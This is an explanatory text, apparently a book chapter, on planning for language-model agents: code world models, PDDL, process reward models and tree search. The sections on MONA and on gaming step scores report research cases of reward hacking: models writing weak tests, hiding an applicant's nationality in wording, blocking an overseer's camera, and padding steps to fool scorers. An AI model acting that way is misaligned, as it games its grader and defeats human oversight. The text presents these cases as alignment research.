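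WorldCoder (2024) learned from recorded experience instead of human corrections. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a system that writes several candidate programs, stores them in a tree, and chooses which one to improve next. Lehrach's team at Google DeepMind used a similar tree for its own programs, favouring those that passed many tests or had received few repairs.

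Lehrach's team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the written rules of a game and records of it being played five times, and had it write the game as a Python program. Software turned each recorded move into tests of the next state, the legal moves, the rewards and what each player could see. When a test failed, the error message went back to Gemini. The finished program supplied the predictions for Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that estimates a move's value by simulating many ways the game might continue. The search ran 1,000 simulations before each move.

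The team tried ten games, including four it invented so that Gemini could not have seen them in training. In the five games without hidden information, search with Gemini's program played about as well as search with the game's real code. In nine of the ten games, search with Gemini's program matched or beat Gemini choosing its own moves. The same model wrote the programs and played against them, so a better model does not explain the difference. However, the comparison does not separate the effect of explicit rules from the effect of the extra computing used for search.

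Gin rummy was the hardest game to write as a program. After 500 calls to Gemini, the best program passed only about 80% of its tests, probably because the scoring has several stages that depend on one another. The program still did well against Gemini, but only because Gemini played gin rummy badly.

Card games also need a function that guesses the hidden cards from what a player has seen. The team tested each guess by running it through the program and checking that it reproduced the player's observations. This works even if nobody reveals the hidden cards, though the guesses are then less reliable. In a bargaining game, the share of guesses that passed this check on new data fell from 100% to 67%.

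Gemini wrote value functions for some of the games. The team could not test these by replay, because the records contained no correct values to compare them with, so it had several drafts play one another in a tournament and kept the winner.

### Why passing replay is not proof

Replay tests only the situations in the records. If a rule comes into play in a fraction *r* of games, and the recorded games are independent, the probability that *N* games all miss it is

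(1 − *r*)ᴺ.

Aguilar Martín (2026) studied this problem in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, using a small chess-like game with one extra rule. If the game reaches 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins. The rule decides about 2.5% of games between players who move at random, so there is a 36% chance that it decides none of 40 recorded games. Bringing that chance below 5% takes 117 games, or about 3,000 for a rule that matters once in 1,000 games.

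In one comparison, 43% of games between competent players reached the 100-move limit, compared with 3% of random games. The planner will therefore spend much of its time in situations that records of random games hardly cover.

Aguilar Martín had GPT-5.4-mini write 20 programs from a description that left out the extra rule. Ten of the programs had records that included a game decided by that rule, and none of these passed replay. Nine of the other ten passed. A planner that used these nine programs for its predictions scored 34.5% against the same planner using the true rules, counting a draw as half a win. An even match would give about 50%. Some of that loss may come from other flaws in the programs, since a hand-written version that lacked only the extra rule scored 40.4%. That version agreed with the true game on at least 98% of the states the planner visited, so a program can have high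 average accuracy and still lack a rule that decides games.

Giving the model more examples did not repair the programs. Aguilar Martín supplied 54 real examples of the missing rule and allowed 12 rounds of repair, but neither GPT-5.4-mini nor the larger GPT-5.4 inferred the rule. When the description included the rule, GPT-5.4-mini wrote it correctly on the first attempt. Each kind of repair was run only once, and newer models may infer more. Still, a mismatch that remains after several repairs is a good reason to check the description for a missing rule before collecting more data.

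A better test includes situations that the planner itself reaches. In another of Aguilar Martín's games, a faulty function for guessing hidden information passed all 8,156 checks from 2,000 random games, but the planner using it then lost every game. Replacing one of the random games with one played by a competent planner exposed the fault. A developer can test every position in a very small world. Tic-tac-toe has 5,478 reachable positions, and a program written by a language model matched the true rules in all of them.

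An agent can also keep testing the program during a task by comparing the predicted result of each action with the real one. If they differ, the agent should repair the program and plan again. This check happens only after the action, which is too late if the agent can't undo it.

### Lookahead through a verified program

Sometimes a developer has the rules in writing but no records to replay. For this case, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026), in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, wrote plain-language rules for three simulated worlds (a software project, a shared orchard and a hospital queue). A language model with 7 billion parameters turned each set of rules into a program. Their software accepted a program if it ran without errors and certain required conditions always held. A second model could also review the program.

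A "verified" program can therefore still have the wrong rules. When a 3-billion-parameter model wrote the programs, every one passed these checks, but none handled all the cases correctly.

The larger model's programs predicted all 24 test rollouts of 20 steps exactly, while the same model predicting one step at a time got none completely right. In the software project, the program also gave correct answers when the quantities were ten times larger than usual. It computed about 15,000 steps per second, whereas the language model took about three seconds per step.

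Schwoebel's team then tested whether better predictions led to better decisions in the software project. At each of 12 steps, a planner tried every short sequence of actions inside a world model and took the first action of the best sequence. The final score was the amount of work shipped minus the number of bugs and half the technical debt.

| How the agent chose its actions | Steps of lookahead | Score | Planning time |
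|---|---|---|---|
| Lookahead through the true rules | 3 | 7.5 | under 0.01 s |
| Lookahead through the verified program | 3 | 7.5 | 0.03 s |
| A simple heuristic | none | 5.0 | under 0.01 s |
| Random actions | none | 3.8 | not reported |
| Lookahead through the language model's predictions | 2 | 0.0 | 86 s |

The program did as well as the true rules because it made the same predictions. The score of 0.0 is harder to interpret. The language model was so slow that the planner could look only two steps ahead. Also, whenever the software could not read the model's reply, it assumed that the action had changed nothing, which would have made a useful action look useless. The team did not record how often this happened, so readers cannot separate wrong predictions from formatting failures.

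Another test suggests that wrong predictions alone can lower the score this much. Lookahead through a small neural network trained on 10,000 transitions scored −2.6, even though there were no replies to misread. But lookahead through a table of recorded transitions scored 5.7, although it also failed on unfamiliar quantities. An imperfect world model can therefore be worse than none, but isn't always. The experiment is also weak evidence about frontier models, which predict far better than a model of 7 billion parameters.

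The programs became unreliable as the number of rules grew. With four interacting rules, the 7-billion-parameter model's programs answered every test question correctly. With eight rules they answered 53% correctly, and with 16 only 15%. Stronger models can write longer programs, but errors are still likely where many rules affect one another, as they do in gin rummy scoring.

An easy way to find errors without records is to have the model write the program several times and compare the versions. Across 30 programs and 900 comparisons, the answers that differed from the majority were exactly the wrong ones. This method fails if most versions contain the same misreading of an ambiguous rule.

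The paper mainly proposes using such programs to produce training data, since they can generate any number of examples with exact answers. In one test, the team trained a model on 128 puzzles about hidden rules for changing lists. It then solved 40% of 60 new puzzles, compared with 6% after the same training with scrambled answers. In a set of simulated medical diagnoses, training raised the accuracy of a very small model from 37% to 66%, but a model with 32 billion parameters improved only from 78% to 81%, a gain that could be due to chance. A related method that trained on each puzzle's own examples had no effect on visual puzzles, where the model had to work out the relevant facts from a picture.

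### What PDDL adds to a current model

If a strong model already plans well, having it write PDDL may add nothing. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes both the actions and the problem in PDDL and sends them to a classical planner. A language model reads any error messages and chooses a helper to make repairs. The helpers are prompts for particular jobs, such as fixing syntax or checking the order of events, plus one whose prompt the model writes as needed. The system runs for at most four rounds.

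The table shows the percentage of tasks solved in four parts of PlanBench, averaged over three runs of 50 tasks each:

| | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with PDDL system | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with PDDL system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3 | 90.0 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Logistics | 49.3 | 100 | 96.8 | 97.5 |
| Block stacking, renamed | 33.3 | 100 | 97.0 | 97.3 |
| Logistics, obfuscated | 7.3 | 100 | 97.5 | 97.3 |

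GPT-5.4 could evidently describe these tasks much better than it could solve them, at least with the settings used here. Gemini 3 Flash had almost no room to improve. GPT-5-mini, a small model, graded the plans by comparing them with reference answers. When it graded the same plans by unaided GPT-5.4 three times, the scores on each kind of task varied by 6.8 points on average. That variation is far too small to explain GPT-5.4's improvement, but it makes the small differences for Gemini meaningless.

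In Sokoban puzzles with very long corridors, however, the system reduced Gemini 3 Flash's success rate from 76% to 68% and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 78% to 20%. It also did not clearly help the two stronger models schedule meetings and trips, where the difficulty is satisfying many constraints at once.

In Laule and colleagues' PDDLCoder, a language model writes PDDL, runs the Fast Downward planner, and decides for itself what to repair next. Another model reads the plan and the original description, but not the PDDL, and looks for steps that make no sense. Each plan is then graded by carrying it out in a simulator that the planning system never sees, rather than by a language model. Using DeepSeek V4 Flash, PDDLCoder solved 95 of 106 problems (89.6%), compared with 79 (74.5%) when the same model reasoned and wrote the plan directly. Each method was run only once.

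The improvement depended on the model that reviewed the plans. Without that review, PDDLCoder solved 73 problems, fewer than direct planning. The review helped most in a domain where a robot sorts coloured rings on pegs, raising the share of problems solved from 40% to 93%. The written rules for this domain often omitted the fact that a ring underneath another ring cannot move, much like GPT-4's mistake in 2023. DeepSeek solved 97% of these problems when it wrote the plans directly, so it could follow this rule while planning and still leave it out when writing the rules.

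This is a drawback of making a world model explicit. A classical planner works only from the rules it is given, so it will use any impossible shortcut they allow. Weak models have a more basic problem, which is writing valid PDDL at all. Llama 4 Scout, an older open model, failed to do so for 99 of the 106 problems.

### Hidden rules

When nobody can supply the rules, a model has to infer them from what it observes. Schwoebel and colleagues removed the written rules from their software project and gave the 7-billion-parameter model only recorded transitions. Its programs answered 43% of the test questions correctly, down from 100% with the rules. Two larger models scored 33% and 43%. The recorded transitions came from random actions, which rarely built up enough technical debt to show how debt causes bugs.

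Choosing informative actions helped more than using a larger model. The team listed 108 possible versions of the rules and had a program take whichever action would best distinguish between the remaining versions. It identified the correct version in all five trials, after about 11 actions on average. Random actions left two of the five trials unresolved.

*Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?* (Menaged, Lior et al., 2026) tested whether language models can choose informative experiments themselves. Each model had to discover a hidden finite automaton, a machine that reads a string one letter at a time, moves between states as it reads, and accepts or rejects the string according to its final state. The model could ask whether the automaton accepted a particular string (a membership query) or propose a complete automaton (an equivalence query). If the proposal was wrong, the model received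 a string that one automaton accepted and the other rejected.

Equivalence queries matter because no finite number of membership queries can settle which automaton is correct. *Canonical Algebraic Generators in Automata Learning* (2023), a thesis on these methods, credits this result to Moore. However many strings have been tried, a larger automaton can give the same answers on all of them and a different answer on a longer one. Equivalence queries aren't available in the real world, so engineers usually approximate them with tests. Replay is one such approximation and has the same weakness.

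Even with perfect answers to both kinds of query, the language models often failed to identify the automata. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the six, identified 85% of automata with four or five states, but no model identified more than 25% of those with eight or nine. Two classical algorithms, L-star and TTT, identified all of them. On the larger automata that Gemini solved, it needed about 46% more queries than TTT. GPT-5.4 and two other models that ran without a reasoning mode identified no automata with four or more states.

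To find out why the models failed, Menaged's team gave the answers each model had collected to classical algorithms that infer an automaton from a fixed set of examples. If any of these algorithms succeeded, the model had enough information but had drawn the wrong conclusion, and if they all failed, it had asked the wrong questions. Every model made both kinds of mistake, and the weaker ones mostly asked the wrong questions. The models also lost track of what they had learned. After about 60 queries, even the most consistent one used a fifth of its queries to ask things it could have worked out from earlier replies.

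Newer models may do better, but a developer doesn't have to rely on that. If an environment behaves like a small automaton, the language model can call a program such as TTT to choose the queries. Such programs need a fixed list of actions, consistent answers and a way to return to the starting state before each query, so they may work for a device with a reset button but won't work for a conversation with a customer.

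### Open-ended human settings

With people, often no list of facts is complete enough. Guan and colleagues saw a mild version of this problem in their household tasks. Some instructions specified an order of events that the facts in the PDDL could not express, and GPT-4's plans followed that order even when they failed for other reasons. The classical planner also sometimes made choices that broke no rule but that most people wouldn't make, such as leaving a knife on top of a toaster, while GPT-4 rarely made such odd choices.

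A developer could add a rule about knives and toasters, but there will always be another case the rules miss. Nobody can write the preconditions for a customer accepting an apology or a colleague agreeing to work late. But much of the same job may still follow exact rules. An agent that handles complaints could use a program to work out which refunds are allowed and how they would affect the account, and a language model to predict how the customer would respond to each offer. The program's results are as reliable as its rules, and the agent can treat the language model's predictions as guesses.

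## Score each step

A goal test passes only when the work is finished, so an agent that relies on it alone may discover a bad step long after taking it. Scoring each step gives earlier warning. The score should separately assess whether the step is legal, whether it brings the agent closer to the goal, and whether the agent can undo it.

Putting B on C, the tempting first move in the three-block problem, is legal and easy to undo, but it takes the arm further from the goal because B has to come off again. Here are four first steps that a language model might suggest:

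| Step | Legal? | Moves left afterwards (3 before) | Can the arm undo it? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A onto B | No, C is on A | – | – | 0 |
| B onto C | Yes | 4 | Yes | 0.5 |
| C onto B | Yes | 3 | Yes | 0.75 |
| C to the table | Yes | 2 | Yes | 1 |

The last column uses a scale that Pisano and Navigli (2026) devised in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*. An illegal step scores 0. A legal step scores 0.25 if it leads to a dead end, 0.5 if the best remaining plan has to reverse it, 0.75 if it is any other detour, and 1 if it is on a shortest plan. In Sokoban, pushing a box into the wrong corner scores 0.25 because the player can't pull it out. No step in the blocks world scores 0.25, because the arm can reverse every move.

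A single scale is convenient for training but a poor guide for a running agent, because it scores a dead end higher than an illegal move. Most environments reject an illegal move and leave the state unchanged, while a dead end loses the task.

The software also doesn't enforce some written rules. A booking system may refund any ticket, even one that is non-refundable under the airline's policy, so the developer has to add the policy to the preconditions.

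### The chance of success, and how it changes

Outside toy problems, nobody can count the moves left, so researchers usually measure nearness to the goal as a chance of success. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, give definitions for models that solve mathematics problems, and the same definitions work for agents. The value *V*(*s*) is the chance that a particular agent reaches the goal from state *s*. The action value *Q*(*s*, *a*) is its chance of final success if it takes action *a* in that state. Progress is the change that the action makes:

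*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*).

A process reward is a score for a single step, and a process reward model learns to predict these scores. Earlier systems that scored steps automatically used the action value as the process reward, but Setlur's team argues for using progress instead.

Suppose an agent completes the tower in 60% of attempts from the starting position, in 90% after moving C to the table, and in 40% after putting B on C. Moving C to the table then has an action value of 0.9 and progress of +0.3. Putting B on C has an action value of 0.4 and progress of −0.2.

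The two measures rank actions from the same state in the same order, because *V*(*s*) is the same for all of them, but they can rank steps from different states differently. Setlur's team describes one step that lowers the chance of success by 0.05 and another, from a different state, that raises it by 0.20. If the first takes the chance from 0.80 to 0.75 and the second from 0.30 to 0.50, action value ranks the harmful step higher. The team therefore scores steps by *Q* + α*A*. With α = 2, the harmful step scores 0.65 and the helpful one 0.90. The choice of measure matters for training and for search over alternative steps, but not for an agent only choosing its next action.

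The scores also depend on which model finishes the work. A very strong model can recover from almost any step and a very weak one fails whatever the step, so neither helps separate good steps from bad. Setlur and colleagues measure progress with a second model of suitable strength, which can be weaker than the one they want to improve. In their mathematics tests, search guided by these scores was over 8% more accurate than using a model that scores only outcomes to choose among finished solutions. Training with the scores needed about a fifth as many samples.

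*AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to agents that use websites. In one example, an agent has to log in before it can post a comment. Opening the login page moves it away from its target page, so a score based on distance from that page would penalize a necessary step. An accurate estimate of the chance of success would avoid this problem, but learned estimates are rough, so Xi's team trains its model to predict both the chance of success and how it changes from one step to the next. In a simulated shop, search guided by this model scored 76.0, compared with 54.5 when the model was trained on the chance of success alone. In a simpler grid-world game, the scores were almost equal, at 89.8 and 89.1.

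### SayCan

A robot provided an early case of scoring steps from two sources. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, describe SayCan, a Google system for a robot in an office kitchen. Asked for help with a spilled drink, a language model might suggest a vacuum cleaner, which is no use if the kitchen has none. SayCan therefore gave the model a fixed list of skills, such as "find a sponge" and "pick up the sponge", and scored each one as

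chance that the skill is a useful next step × chance that the robot can complete it now.

The language model supplied the first number. A value function, trained on the robot's own attempts at each skill, used the camera image to estimate the second, the chance of completing the skill. For example, the language model might rate picking up the sponge at 0.6 and finding one at 0.3. If no sponge is in view, the chances of completing those skills might be 0.1 and 0.9. The products are 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge first.

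On 101 instructions, SayCan chose a correct sequence of skills 84% of the time, compared with 67% when the language model chose alone. The gap was widest on the 11 instructions that depended on the current situation, such as whether the robot was already holding a can. SayCan planned 64% of those correctly, while the language model alone planned 18% correctly.

SayCan's value function covers one skill at a time, so it estimates whether the robot can take the step, which is roughly a legality check. Only the language model evaluates whether the step serves the goal, and it also determines when to stop. On long tasks, most failures came from stopping too early, for example after bringing one of two objects. A separate goal test could have caught these failures.

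### Where step scores come from

People can label steps by hand. PRM800K, the best-known collection, has about 800,000 steps from solutions to mathematics problems, each labelled good, neutral or bad. Such labels are expensive and not always right. According to Pisano and Navigli, annotators qualified if they agreed with reference labels more than 75% of the time.

A program can label steps without annotators by having a model complete each solution repeatedly, though this takes computing time. In *Math-Shepherd* (2023), the program cuts off a solution after a given step, has a model finish it several times, and checks the final answers. The step's soft label is the share of completions that reach the correct answer, and its hard label is "good" if any of them does. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) describes a way to find the first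 error with less computation. The program has the model complete the solution from its midpoint, then searches the second half if any completion reaches the correct answer and the first half if none does. Repeated halving finds the error in a 16-step solution in four rounds.

This assumes that a completion can't succeed after a wrong step. But the completing model may repair the mistake, as *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) points out. If it does so one time in five, there is an 83% chance that at least one of eight completions will succeed and the hard label will count the wrong step as good. The soft label is fairer but noisy. When the true chance of success is 50%, an estimate from eight completions has a standard error of 18 percentage points, which is more than many steps change that chance.

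Repeated completion also requires returning to the same state repeatedly, which is easy in a simulation. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, used repeated runs to score steps in simulated household tasks, and small models trained with the scores outperformed GPT-4o. Xi and colleagues avoid returning to earlier states by using a temporal-difference estimate. The agent goes through a task once, and the scorer adjusts its estimate at each step towards its estimate at the next. If the estimated chance of success is 50% before a search and 70% after it, the 20-point rise counts in favour of the search. The actual outcome sets the score of the last step.

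Formal planning tasks provide exact labels for each step. Pisano and Navigli used a classical planner to label about a million steps from nearly 15,000 problems in 11 domains, then trained process reward models on these steps and on mathematics. They scored each model on finding the first error in a run, using the harmonic mean of its accuracy on runs with and without errors. A leading model trained on mathematics scored 30.7 on planning tasks, and 91.2 after further training on planning. In the one domain they had kept out of training, its score rose from 17.3 to 90.3.

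The gain outside planning was much smaller. The same model's score rose from 28.2 to 31.8 on questions in science, medicine and logic, and barely changed on one mathematics benchmark. A developer who has formal rules can already get exact scores from the planner, so the trained model is mainly useful where such rules don't exist, and the evidence that it helps there is modest.

Fixed checks on intermediate results can also produce scores. For *TRCA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model write checklists before training began, covering useful evidence, invalid actions and completed subgoals. Of the runs they sampled from a small untrained agent, 96.5% failed, but 72.2% of the actions in those failed runs still gave a useful signal. In *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning*, Xu, Pei and colleagues (2026) used programs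 to check, for example, whether an equation balances or a quoted passage appears in its source. Adding these scores to training raised accuracy on multi-step questions from 57.73% to 60.18%. Passing a check establishes only the property tested, so a correctly quoted passage may still be irrelevant.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

A method published in June 2026 needs no step labels and no separate scorer. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, compare a model that has been through reinforcement learning with an earlier version of itself. If the training worked, it made good actions more likely and bad ones less likely. Their "progress advantage" is

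*A*(*s*, *a*) = β log( *p*after(*a* | *s*) / *p*before(*a* | *s*) ),

where β is a constant that sets how strongly the training discouraged changes from the earlier version. With β = 1, an action whose probability rose from 0.2 to 0.6 scores log 3, or about 1.10. One whose probability fell from 0.4 to 0.1 scores about −1.39.

Oh's team proves that this score equals the advantage under the training objective if the trained model is the best possible one for that objective. The proof holds even if the environment responds unpredictably. However, no one can confirm that a real model meets the condition. The score also measures progress towards whatever the training rewarded, which may not be the user's goal.

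The team tested the method by having an agent attempt each task eight times and choosing the attempt with the best score. Across four benchmarks, this raised the average success rate of Gemma4-4B from 33.1% with a random choice to 38.8%, and that of Qwen3.5-9B from 54.7% to 62.1%. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit because the team chose the best way of combining the scores of individual words separately for each task, but a fixed method still beat the alternatives.

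The team also used the scores to predict which customer-service runs would succeed. The predictions were better than Claude Sonnet 4.6's for three of four agents on airline tasks, and worse for three of four on retail tasks.

The method needs word probabilities from both versions of the model, and companies rarely release the exact earlier version. In a controlled test on Sokoban, the method picked a successful run every time when it used the exact earlier version. With a related model instead, it beat random choice by only 4.1 percentage points.

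### How well models judge steps

A developer can also simply ask a strong language model to judge each step. Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, tested how well this works. They collected 1,000 runs by having five models attempt 200 tasks, which included research questions, software function calls and customer service. Human experts then labelled all 8,509 steps:

- **+1** for a correct step that advances the task;
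- **0** for a reasonable step that achieves little, such as opening a valid link to a page that turns out to be missing;
- **−1** for a wrong or harmful step.

After an error, later steps that depend on it also get −1 until the agent corrects it or moves on to something independent. Two experts labelled each run separately, agreed on 89.1% of steps, and settled the rest by discussion. They could see labels suggested by three language models, which might have influenced them. When a separate group relabelled 100 runs without the suggestions, they agreed with the original labels on 84.06% of steps, so any influence was probably small.

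Fan's team then had 20 models label the same steps. These seven cover the range of results:

| Model | Steps labelled correctly | Runs with the first error correctly located |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, thinking | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Kimi K2.5, thinking | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 74.8% | 61.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, thinking | 72.8% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 68.5% | 52.0% |
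| Qwen3-8B | 57.1% | 40.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.3% | 37.5% |

Because the correct score is +1 for roughly 63% of the steps, a program that approved every step would beat eight of the 20 models. All eight are open models, and most are small. The last column, which also counts error-free runs that a model correctly recognizes, matters more to a builder who wants to stop an agent before one mistake causes others. Even the best model got about a third of the runs wrong, though newer models may do better.

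Both models whose errors the team examined in detail gave +1, the score for approval, too often, especially the weaker one. Neutral steps were the hardest to score, perhaps because the value of a search may become clear only when the agent uses what it found.

Step scores still helped to choose among finished runs. For each of 53 research questions, a judge model could pick one of eight runs either by taking the first it thought had succeeded or by using its step scores to choose among all the runs it thought had succeeded.

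| Judge | Outcome only | Outcome, then steps | Extra questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 37.7% | 43.4% | 3 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 35.9% | 50.9% | 8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 47.2% | 49.1% | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, thinking | 56.6% | 64.2% | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 56.6% | 58.5% | 1 |

All five judges improved, though two improved by only one question. Using the most common answer from the eight runs, without a judge, scored 49.1%, which matched or beat two of the judges with step scores. A perfect judge would have scored 77.4%.

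### Steps that the agent cannot undo

An agent that clicks the wrong link can go back, but it can't unsend an email or restore a deleted file that has no copy. Fan and colleagues cite such irreversible actions as a reason to judge steps early. However, their −1 label covers every kind of error, so the benchmark doesn't show whether models catch the irreversible ones.

A program can use a formal description of the actions to find many irreversible steps. If an action changes whether a fact is true and no action can change it back, the agent can't undo the step. For example, no action can make "the customer has received the email" false once it is true. Steps that pass this check may still be irreversible, because the action that would reverse them may have preconditions that no longer hold. A planner can find out by searching for a sequence of actions that restores the old state.

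This check is necessary even when a plan is likely to succeed. If the goal is to free 10 gigabytes of disk space, a plan that deletes family photographs passes the goal test just as one that deletes temporary files does.

A judge that approves too readily is most dangerous when a step can't be undone. Suppose 100 of 1,000 proposed deletions are wrong, and a judge approves 95% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. It approves 855 right deletions and 40 wrong ones, so 4.5% of the deletions it allows are mistakes. Making the step reversible is often safer, for example by moving files to a holding folder or saving an email as a draft until a person has looked at it.

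### Reward approval instead of outcomes

There is also a safety argument for judging each step during training by whether an overseer approves of it, rather than by how it turns out. Training on outcomes can teach a model to exploit faults in the grader, including faults nobody has noticed. Process supervision rewards individual steps, so people can give credit for work they understand. But in ordinary reinforcement learning, a step also gets credit for the rewards that follow it, so an agent can still learn to take an early step that makes a later check easier to fool.

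Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, remove that credit. For each step, ordinary training maximizes

reward for this step + expected rewards for later steps,

while MONA maximizes

reward for this step + the overseer's approval of this step.

The overseer's approval is a forecast of how useful the step will be. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways the overseer can recognize as useful.

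The team compared MONA with ordinary training in three small settings. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. A judge rewarded valid tests without checking whether they covered the whole task. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write very simple tests that poor code could pass. With MONA, it earned less reward during training, but its code did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

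In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from that version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the nationality in the tone of the rewritten version, which described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, changing the nationality did not affect the decisions, and the model scored about as well as it could without that information.

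The third setting was a grid in which an agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the task after one box. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in one box as intended.

An agent trained with MONA can't learn a good strategy whose value the overseer fails to see. The researchers gave the example of a move that the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. They advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, because developers could probably still detect and correct the cheating that MONA targets before it did serious harm. That advice depends on how capable the models are and how well people can monitor them, so it may not hold for later systems.

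MONA's protection also disappears if the approval depends on real outcomes. In the loan task, the team tried basing approval of a summary on how well a fixed copy of the model made decisions from it. The hidden signals came back because the copy responded to them. Repeated completion scores steps in much the same way, so a process reward model trained on its labels does not provide this protection.

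### When agents game the step scores

MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognized the test inputs and printed the expected answers. An agent can also learn to make a step look better to the overseer than it is.

Learned step scorers are easy to fool. In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues trained a small model on competition mathematics using only a process reward model's scores. The scores rose above 0.9, but fewer than 4% of the answers were right. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that models learned to add unnecessary steps under some scoring rules and to put the whole solution into one step under another. When a solution's score is the average of its step scores, padding can raise it. For example, one doubtful step scored 0.4 and nine trivial steps scored 1.0 average 0.94.

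Adding up the progress made at each step removes the reward for padding, because the total for a run is the final chance of success minus the chance at the start, however many steps lie between. In the earlier example, putting B on C scores −0.2 and taking it off again scores +0.2, so the detour adds nothing to the total. But this depends on accurate estimates, and an agent can still gain by misleading the scorer about the last step. Zhang and colleagues use a similar safeguard in one part of their reward, which credits each item on the positive checklists only the first time the agent satisfies it.

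Using step scores only to choose among finished runs puts less pressure on the scorer, but how the scores are combined still matters. In *AgentProcessBench*, choosing the run with the most approved steps did worse than choosing the one with the highest share of approved steps, for all five judges. However, using the share favours agents that give up early. The weakest of the five agents had a fairly high share of correct steps because it often stopped before it could make more mistakes.

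## Search over alternative steps

A step score is most useful when there are other steps to compare. Search keeps those steps available, so the agent can recover from a bad score, which the simple planning loop could not do. Search can be run by an external program that prompts the language model for several next steps and selects which to pursue. It can also happen within the model's chain of thought, where the model writes that an idea has failed and tries another.

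### Tree of Thoughts

The best-known early method of the first kind is Tree of Thoughts, from 2023. It treats each partial solution as a node in a tree. The model proposes several ways to continue from a node and then rates how promising each result is. An ordinary search algorithm uses these ratings to select which node to continue from.

One of its tests was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with +, −, × and ÷ to make 24. From 4, 5, 6 and 10, the step 10 − 6 = 4 leaves 4, 4 and 5, which is promising because 4 × 5 + 4 = 24. The step 4 + 6 = 10 leaves 5, 10 and 10, which cannot make 24. In an example from *How Far are LLMs from Real Search?* (2025), a language model gave the two sets of remaining numbers sensible scores of 0.7 and 0.1. But in another puzzle, it gave 6, 9 and 10 its top score of 1, although they cannot make 24 either.

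Tree of Thoughts can still find a solution when some scores are wrong, because it keeps several nodes after each step. With five nodes kept at each step, GPT-4 solved 74% of 100 hard puzzles, compared with 4% when it wrote a single chain of thought. Even with 100 separate chain-of-thought attempts at each puzzle, GPT-4 found a correct solution for only 49% of the puzzles.

The method needs many calls to the model. Suppose the model proposes eight steps from each node, scores each result three times, and keeps the best five. The first step takes one call for proposals and 24 for scores. The second and third steps start from five nodes, so each takes five calls for proposals and 120 for scores. That makes 275 calls for one puzzle, compared with one for a chain of thought.

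The model also has to be good enough to propose valid steps. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) left the Game of 24 out of its tests because more than 40% of the actions proposed by Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, were invalid.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Tree of Thoughts judges a partial solution by looking at it. Monte Carlo tree search continues from it to the end of the task and records how well that went. *Reasoning with Language Model Is Planning with World Model* calls its version RAP, for "Reasoning via Planning". In each round, the program starts at the top of the tree and repeatedly moves to the state with the highest value of

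*V*(*s*) + *w* √( ln *N*(*p*) / *N*(*s*) ).

Here *V*(*s*) is the average reward of the runs that have passed through state *s*, *N*(*s*) is the number of those runs, and *N*(*p*) is the number that have passed through *p*, the state before *s*. The second term is a bonus for states that few runs have reached, and *w* sets its size. Without the bonus, the search could abandon a good move after one unlucky run.

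Take the three blocks again, with C on A, and stop each run after three moves. A run earns 1 if it reaches the goal, 0.5 if it ends with half the goal true, and 0 otherwise. Suppose there have been eight runs, the tree contains only the three possible first moves, and *w* is 1:

| First move | Runs | Average reward | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B onto C | 4 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 1.22 |
| C to the table | 2 | 0.25 | 1.02 | 1.27 |
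| C onto B | 2 | 0 | 1.02 | 1.02 |

B onto C has the best average because those runs put B on C, took it off and put it back, which left half the goal true. The ninth round goes like this:

1. Selection: the program picks C to the table, which has the highest total although its average is lower.
2. Expansion: it adds the six moves that are legal from there, along with the state that each would lead to.
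3. Simulation: it tries one of them, B onto C, and continues with A onto B. The goal test passes, so the run earns 1.
4. Update: it adds this reward to the average of every state on the path. For C to the table, the new average is (2 × 0.25 + 1) / 3 = 0.5.

A planner that needs only one valid plan can stop here. If it kept searching, moving C to the table would now have the higher score, 1.36 versus 1.24.

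RAP used LLaMA-33B, an open model with 33 billion parameters, both to rate the moves and to predict their results. The table shows the share of block-stacking problems solved, grouped by the length of the shortest plan:

| Method | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, chain of thought | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| LLaMA-33B, best of 10 plans | 23% | 7% | 0% |
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 50% | 63% | 40% |
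| LLaMA-33B, RAP with 20 rounds | 100% | 88% | 42% |

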